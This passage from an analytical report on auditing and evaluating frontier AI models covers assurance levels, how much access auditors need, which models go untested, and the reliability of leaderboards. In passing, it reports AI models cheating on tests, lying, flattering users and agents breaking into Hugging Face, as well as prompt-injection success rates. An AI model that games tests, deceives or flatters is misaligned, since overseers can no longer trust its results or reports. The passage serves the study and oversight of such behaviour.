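| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

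Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's first review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the earliest AAL-1 audits. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested quickly.

Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that an AAL-1 audit of each of the 84 launches in 2025 would have cost about $25 million to $50 million. One AAL-2 audit of each of the ten developers would have cost $10 million or somewhat more. Auditing the companies therefore looks cheaper and deeper, but it would have produced only ten sets of findings for 84 launches. Brundage and colleagues don't expect company audits to replace tests of individual models, since they also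 want reviews after major releases.

The February and March exercise at four companies doesn't fit neatly into one level. METR had more access to internal models and to information about how the companies monitored them than a typical AAL-1 audit provides, but it studied only loss of control. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

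### Trading access for data and computing

Higher assurance levels require access that companies are reluctant to give. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this case and studies whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or compute.

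One study simulated audits by training a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. It varied the probe's size, the number of queries the probe could use and how much of the target model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answers. Higher levels added the probabilities behind those answers, then the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with those nearest the output. The study repeated each combination 64 times.

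The probes had three tasks:

- Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories).
- Detect when a dishonest developer reports the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor chose, using 1,500 small classifiers.
- Detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

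For the fairness task, more access rarely helped. It reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, where a gap of 0.10 means that a model approves, say, 60% of one group and 50% of another. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. It makes sense that more access helped little, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which any user can collect.

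Catching the dishonest developer required access to more than the model's yes-or-no answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes given only those answers stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Access to the underlying score added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retained traces of the real input that later layers had lost.

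For lies, almost all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. On average, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 examples, and 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 examples. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. However, probes for Mistral's model, one of the four language models, kept improving with deeper layers, and extra data could make up for having no hidden layers.

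These results suggest that evaluators could check many closed models for unfair treatment through their public interfaces, without waiting for deeper access. To check for lying, they might ask each developer for access to one hidden layer instead of the whole model, which more developers might accept.

However, the researchers trained the lie detectors on cases where somebody had instructed the model to lie, and the detectors were much worse at recognising other kinds of lie. With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on others. When a model gave a wrong answer because a user had stated a harmful purpose, probes for two of the language models did no better than guessing. More training examples often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had fitted too closely to the kind they were trained on.

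The two experiments with classifiers are even further from a real audit. Each classifier took only five inputs, and the probes learned from more than a thousand similar models for which the researchers already knew the right answer. Nobody has a thousand frontier models with known faults to train probes on. Goyal and colleagues say their three tasks don't represent all audits, and that researchers need full access to a model to work out how much access an auditor could do without. They didn't test dangerous abilities such as hacking or help with weapons, so AISI and METR can't use the results to work out how much access those tests need.

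## What partial coverage tells the public and policymakers

METR warns that its time horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models. The warning also applies to AISI's and CAISI's results, because none of the three picks models at random. A test gives evidence about the model tested, and how much we can infer from it about untested models depends on how the evaluator chose and why the other models have no result.

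### Why a model may have no result

A model often has no test results because no evaluator chose it. METR left some older models out of its January 2026 revision because they had been far from the frontier, so a reader could guess that those models were fairly weak at long software tasks. That guess doesn't extend to other risks, because a model that METR skips as unremarkable at programming could still be unusually good at chemistry.

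An evaluator may also have wanted to test a model but failed to get access, as happened to AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1. The gap in coverage then reflects a decision by a company or a government and isn't evidence of what the model can do.

Some tests are unfinished, and others have results that aren't yet on the page where people look for them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that, as of 6 October 2026, the last logged update on METR's time horizons page was from 8 May. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but a reader who checked only the log would not have known.

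Other results stay private, wholly or in part. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar arrangement at one developer, where outside evaluators can publish independently after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. If companies approve reassuring results more readily than alarming ones, the published results will be more reassuring than the full set. Nobody has shown that this happens, but outsiders can't see any posts that companies didn't approve. OpenAI did approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post, even though it reported a record rate of cheating.

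Finally, a model may be too capable for the test. METR's task suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so the strongest models were among the most likely to have no score. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". A model can be absent from METR's list because it was too weak to be worth measuring or too strong to measure, so a reader who assumes that the absent models are roughly average could overestimate or underestimate their capabilities.

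### What ten chosen models can show about 95

Suppose developers release 95 models in a year, evaluators test ten of them, and three of the ten have a dangerous ability. The share of all 95 models with that ability could be anywhere from 3% (3/95), if none of the 85 untested models have it, to 93% (88/95), if all of them do. The test results alone don't narrow that range, so readers can't assume that the 30% rate among the tested models holds for all 95.

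The economist Charles Manski popularised this approach, which starts with the range that the data allow and then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows it. Each row of the table is based on a different assumption.

| Assumption | Dangerous models among the 95 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten results are correct | 3 to 88 | 3% to 93% |
| The three positive results are correct, but the seven negative ones may be wrong | 3 to 95 | 3% to 100% |
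| A reliable cheap test clears 40 of the untested models | 3 to 48 | 3% to 51% |
| The dangerous share is no higher among untested models than among tested ones | 3 to 28 | 3% to 29% |
| Evaluators picked the ten at random | 8 to 60, with 95% confidence | 8% to 63% |
| Only models above a certain general ability are dangerous, and all 85 untested models are below it | 3 | 3% |

Random selection narrows the range less than one might expect, because ten is a small sample. But evaluators can guarantee it by drawing lots, while the other assumptions depend on facts about untested models.

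The fourth assumption is reasonable for hacking ability if evaluators start with the strongest models. It is much less reasonable for safeguards, because the untested models will include many open-weight ones whose refusals are easy to remove. The dangerous share could well be higher among untested models, so the same ten tests might support a low estimate of the risk from hacking ability but almost no estimate of the risk from weak safeguards.

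The last assumption gives an exact answer, and the test results are a partial check on it. If the three dangerous models are also the three most capable of the ten, the results fit the assumption. If one of the dangerous models ranks seventh in capability, general ability isn't what separates the dangerous models from the rest, and some of the 85 could be dangerous too. A small model trained only on biology would also break the assumption.

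Evaluators could replace some of these assumptions with evidence by testing a random sample of the untested models. If they tested 20 of the 85 and found none dangerous, they could say with 95% confidence that at most ten of the 85 were dangerous, which would put the total at no more than 13 of 95 (14%). At two weeks per test, this would take 40 team-weeks, most of them spent on models that nobody was worried about. A regulator deciding which models to cover might think that worthwhile, but an evaluator whose job is to find new dangers probably would not.

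Some decisions don't depend on what share of models are dangerous. A health minister deciding whether hospitals should prepare for AI-assisted attacks needs to know only whether at least one widely available model can carry them out, and one reliable positive result is enough to show that. A legislature deciding whether to require tests for all 95 models has more reason to ask how many are dangerous.

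### The frontier trend and the models people use

Leaving out weaker models does little harm to an estimate of how fast the best models are improving. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that, for models released since 2023, time horizons doubled every 165 days on its old task suite and every 131 days on its new one. METR thinks the difference arose largely because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

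The trend is also more reliable than the individual scores behind it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised individual time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend itself could still be inaccurate if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis couldn't rule out.

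A frontier trend gives little information about the typical model in use. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours and most people use one that is a year behind on the same path. If the doubling time is 131 days, the frontier improves about sevenfold in a year, so the typical model's time horizon would be about 1.7 hours. If the doubling time is 165 days, it would be 2.6 hours. But nobody knows whether the typical model is a year behind, and a small, cheap model may not follow the same path at all. The trend also describes only some kinds of work. METR found that time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

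Leaving out the strongest models can also distort the frontier trend. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's autumn study of Anthropic included three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study put the speed-up in Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised it. The newsletter argues that with public models alone, one could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

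It is harder to say how well the tested models match the ones people use, because developers seldom publish how many people use each model. They tend to give a total for a whole app, which may switch between several models.

The models that evaluators examine most closely may not be the ones people use most. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 comes as Astra, for complex projects, and Sol, for everyday work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported that many OpenAI employees turn to Sol first. Evaluators have focused more on Astra. AISI's December report on its hardest simulated network was about the two Astra models, and Epoch AI chose Astra when it tested models on its own staff's work. If customers behave like OpenAI's employees, Sol is more widely used than Astra, but OpenAI hasn't published the usage figures that would settle this.

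With those figures, evaluators could report coverage by use as well as by number of models. Suppose a company has three models, which handle 60%, 30% and 10% of its conversations. An evaluator who tests only the least-used model covers a third of the models but just 10% of the use. Testing only the most-used model instead would cover 60% of the use, and would do far more to address harms that grow with ordinary use, though not necessarily deliberate attacks.

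### What public lists leave out

Most people who compare AI models use a public ranking. Evaluators and researchers also use rankings when deciding which models look important enough to test, so a model missing from the rankings may be less likely to get a safety test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, part of Epoch AI's benchmarking hub, can rank a model only after somebody has run benchmarks on it. The hub copies its time horizons from METR, so it also lacks them for models METR hasn't measured. The ranking of the top models depends on which benchmarks are included. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. An evaluator worried about hacking might care more about the software engineering comparison,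 but neither comparison measures whether a model's safeguards work.

LMArena ranks models by popular vote. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), users of the ranking, then called Chatbot Arena, typed a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and picked the more helpful one. The votes produced a rating like those used in chess. Such a ranking rewards answers that people like, but people can like a model that behaves badly, as with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which flattered its users.

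Unpublished results can also distort a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena's ranking, Chatbot Arena, had let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In the study's simulations, a company that tested ten versions raised its best score by about 100 points. On a chess-style scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. The researchers also submitted models to the real ranking and found that a company could gain an advantage even by testing identical versions, because one would score higher by chance.

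LMArena replied that the study contained errors and that any company was free to submit more models. It also said it made no sense to show scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't use. That is a fair point for someone choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't answer the statistical objection, because a reader who sees one score still can't tell whether it was a company's only attempt or the best of ten.

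Artificial Analysis, a testing company, can rank only the models it can run, so its rankings don't cover developers' internal models. Some of its tests concern office work, such as finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. A high score on that test is useful to a bank choosing an assistant, but it isn't evidence about dangerous abilities.

The newest of these lists, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, covers safety. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched it in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks of how AI agents misbehave or fall for attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests, the lowest rate of any model, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Google's models did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the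 model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded less than 3% of the time against two Gemini 4 models and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight Nvidia model.

Neither iAfrica's report nor TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rule for which models Gray Swan includes. Without one, a reader can't tell whether an absent model was unavailable, still waiting for a test or of no interest to Gray Swan.

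Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services when it raised $40 million in May. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia and still reported the poor result for Nvidia's model, which is evidence against simple favouritism.

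IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes another list, CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the second lowest, at 39%. Any OpenAI model on that list must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, yet OpenAI's models took the first four places on Gray Swan's list. The lists are based on different tasks and may cover different OpenAI models. A policymaker who saw only one of them could be misled about which company's models cheat least.

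The choice of models can also affect broader conclusions. iAfrica reported that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones on Gray Swan's tracker. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which looked beyond the most capable models, found that open-weight and closed models were about equally safe overall, though open-weight models scored notably lower on biological risks. These findings could both be right if closed models from the richest companies have unusually good safeguards, while ordinary closed models are no safer than ordinary open-weight ones.

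The research organisation FAR.AI used a much smaller set for its own ranking in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to its subtitle, frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If that is right, the weakest model is the most important one to find, and it may not be among the four.

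### How people have misread results

There are few documented cases of journalists or policymakers misreading a missing or late result. Most documented misreadings concern results that METR did publish. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized people in 2025 for taking METR's first time horizon study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review also wrote in November 2026 that people had often misinterpreted METR's time horizon chart.

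These mistakes matter because the chart is influential well beyond AI research. The Indian Express reported in April that Wall Street investors studied it for signs of a slowdown and that AI companies competed over their scores. METR's own researchers put much less weight on small differences. One of the original study's main authors wrote in a post for METR that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. The author had "no idea" whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

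In February 2026, METR added a very high result for Claude Opus 4.6. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood from feverish to panicked. But Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gave the range for that model's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. METR also corrected a calculation error in March, lowering recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The news report's general impression of fast progress was right, as Kinniment and colleagues confirmed in November, but it rested on an unusually uncertain number.

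METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused another panic in May. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus pointed out that the headline time horizon of about 16 hours was for a 50% chance of success, and that METR's chart for an 80% chance looked much less dramatic. He was right that readers should not take a 50% time horizon as a measure of reliability. But the model's progress also stood out in AISI's hacking tests, so it was not just a quirk of METR's chart.

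The clearest example of a late result is METR's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *tdko's shortform*, a post on an internet forum, reported that METR had "finally" tested the model and found a time horizon of only 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for OpenAI's o3. tdko had expected a higher figure because the model seemed so good otherwise. Until then, anyone judging the model by its reputation would probably have overestimated its time horizon. METR's update log never listed the result, so a reader of the log could easily conclude that METR had ignored Google until 2026.

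The lack of other cases doesn't show that people interpret gaps correctly. Someone who misreads a published number usually quotes it, so others can find the mistake, but someone who assumes that an untested model is safe may use it without ever writing the assumption down.

### What evaluators could publish

The most useful addition would be a list of the models an evaluator considered, with a reason for each one that has no score. METR has published parts of such a list, but it gave no specific reasons for the recent models it named and didn't say which reasons applied to which of the older models it left out. The entries below are invented.

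| Why the model has no score | Example of a public entry |
|---|---|
| Not chosen | Skipped in March: far below the best public models on three quick benchmarks |
| No access | Requested on 2 March; the developer declined |
| Test unfinished | Runs began on 9 March; staff are reviewing possible cheating |
| Result unpublished | Finished on 30 March; the developer has not approved publication |
| Beyond the test's range | Longer than 16 hours; no reliable upper estimate |

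The last entry would be the easiest improvement, because a statistician can analyse a result recorded as "longer than 16 hours" but not a blank. The fourth entry would be the hardest to get developers to accept. Medicine has faced a similar problem with trials that went unreported when the results were disappointing. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients, so that others can see which trials' results were never reported.

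METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) left out evidence that Anthropic had redacted. But METR had negotiated the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where they are relying on METR's judgement. A contract could give evaluators the same right for whole tests.

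Evaluators would have reasons to leave some entries out of a public list of tested and untested models. The list could reveal that an unreleased model exists, but evaluators could wait until its launch to add it. For models not chosen, a short description of the reason would be safer than an exact cut-off, which developers could game. Naming untested models might also attract attackers, but attackers can already try any public model.

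There are also standards for reporting the tests that evaluators do run, including STREAM and AEF-1, which METR's autumn 2025 progress report names. A list of skipped models would complement them, since even a perfect test report leaves readers without information about the models that weren't tested.

One sentence about missing results can be enough for readers to check whether the omission matters. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Even with full marks on those nine, Fable would have caught up with Astra only if it had scored below about 25% on the other 113.
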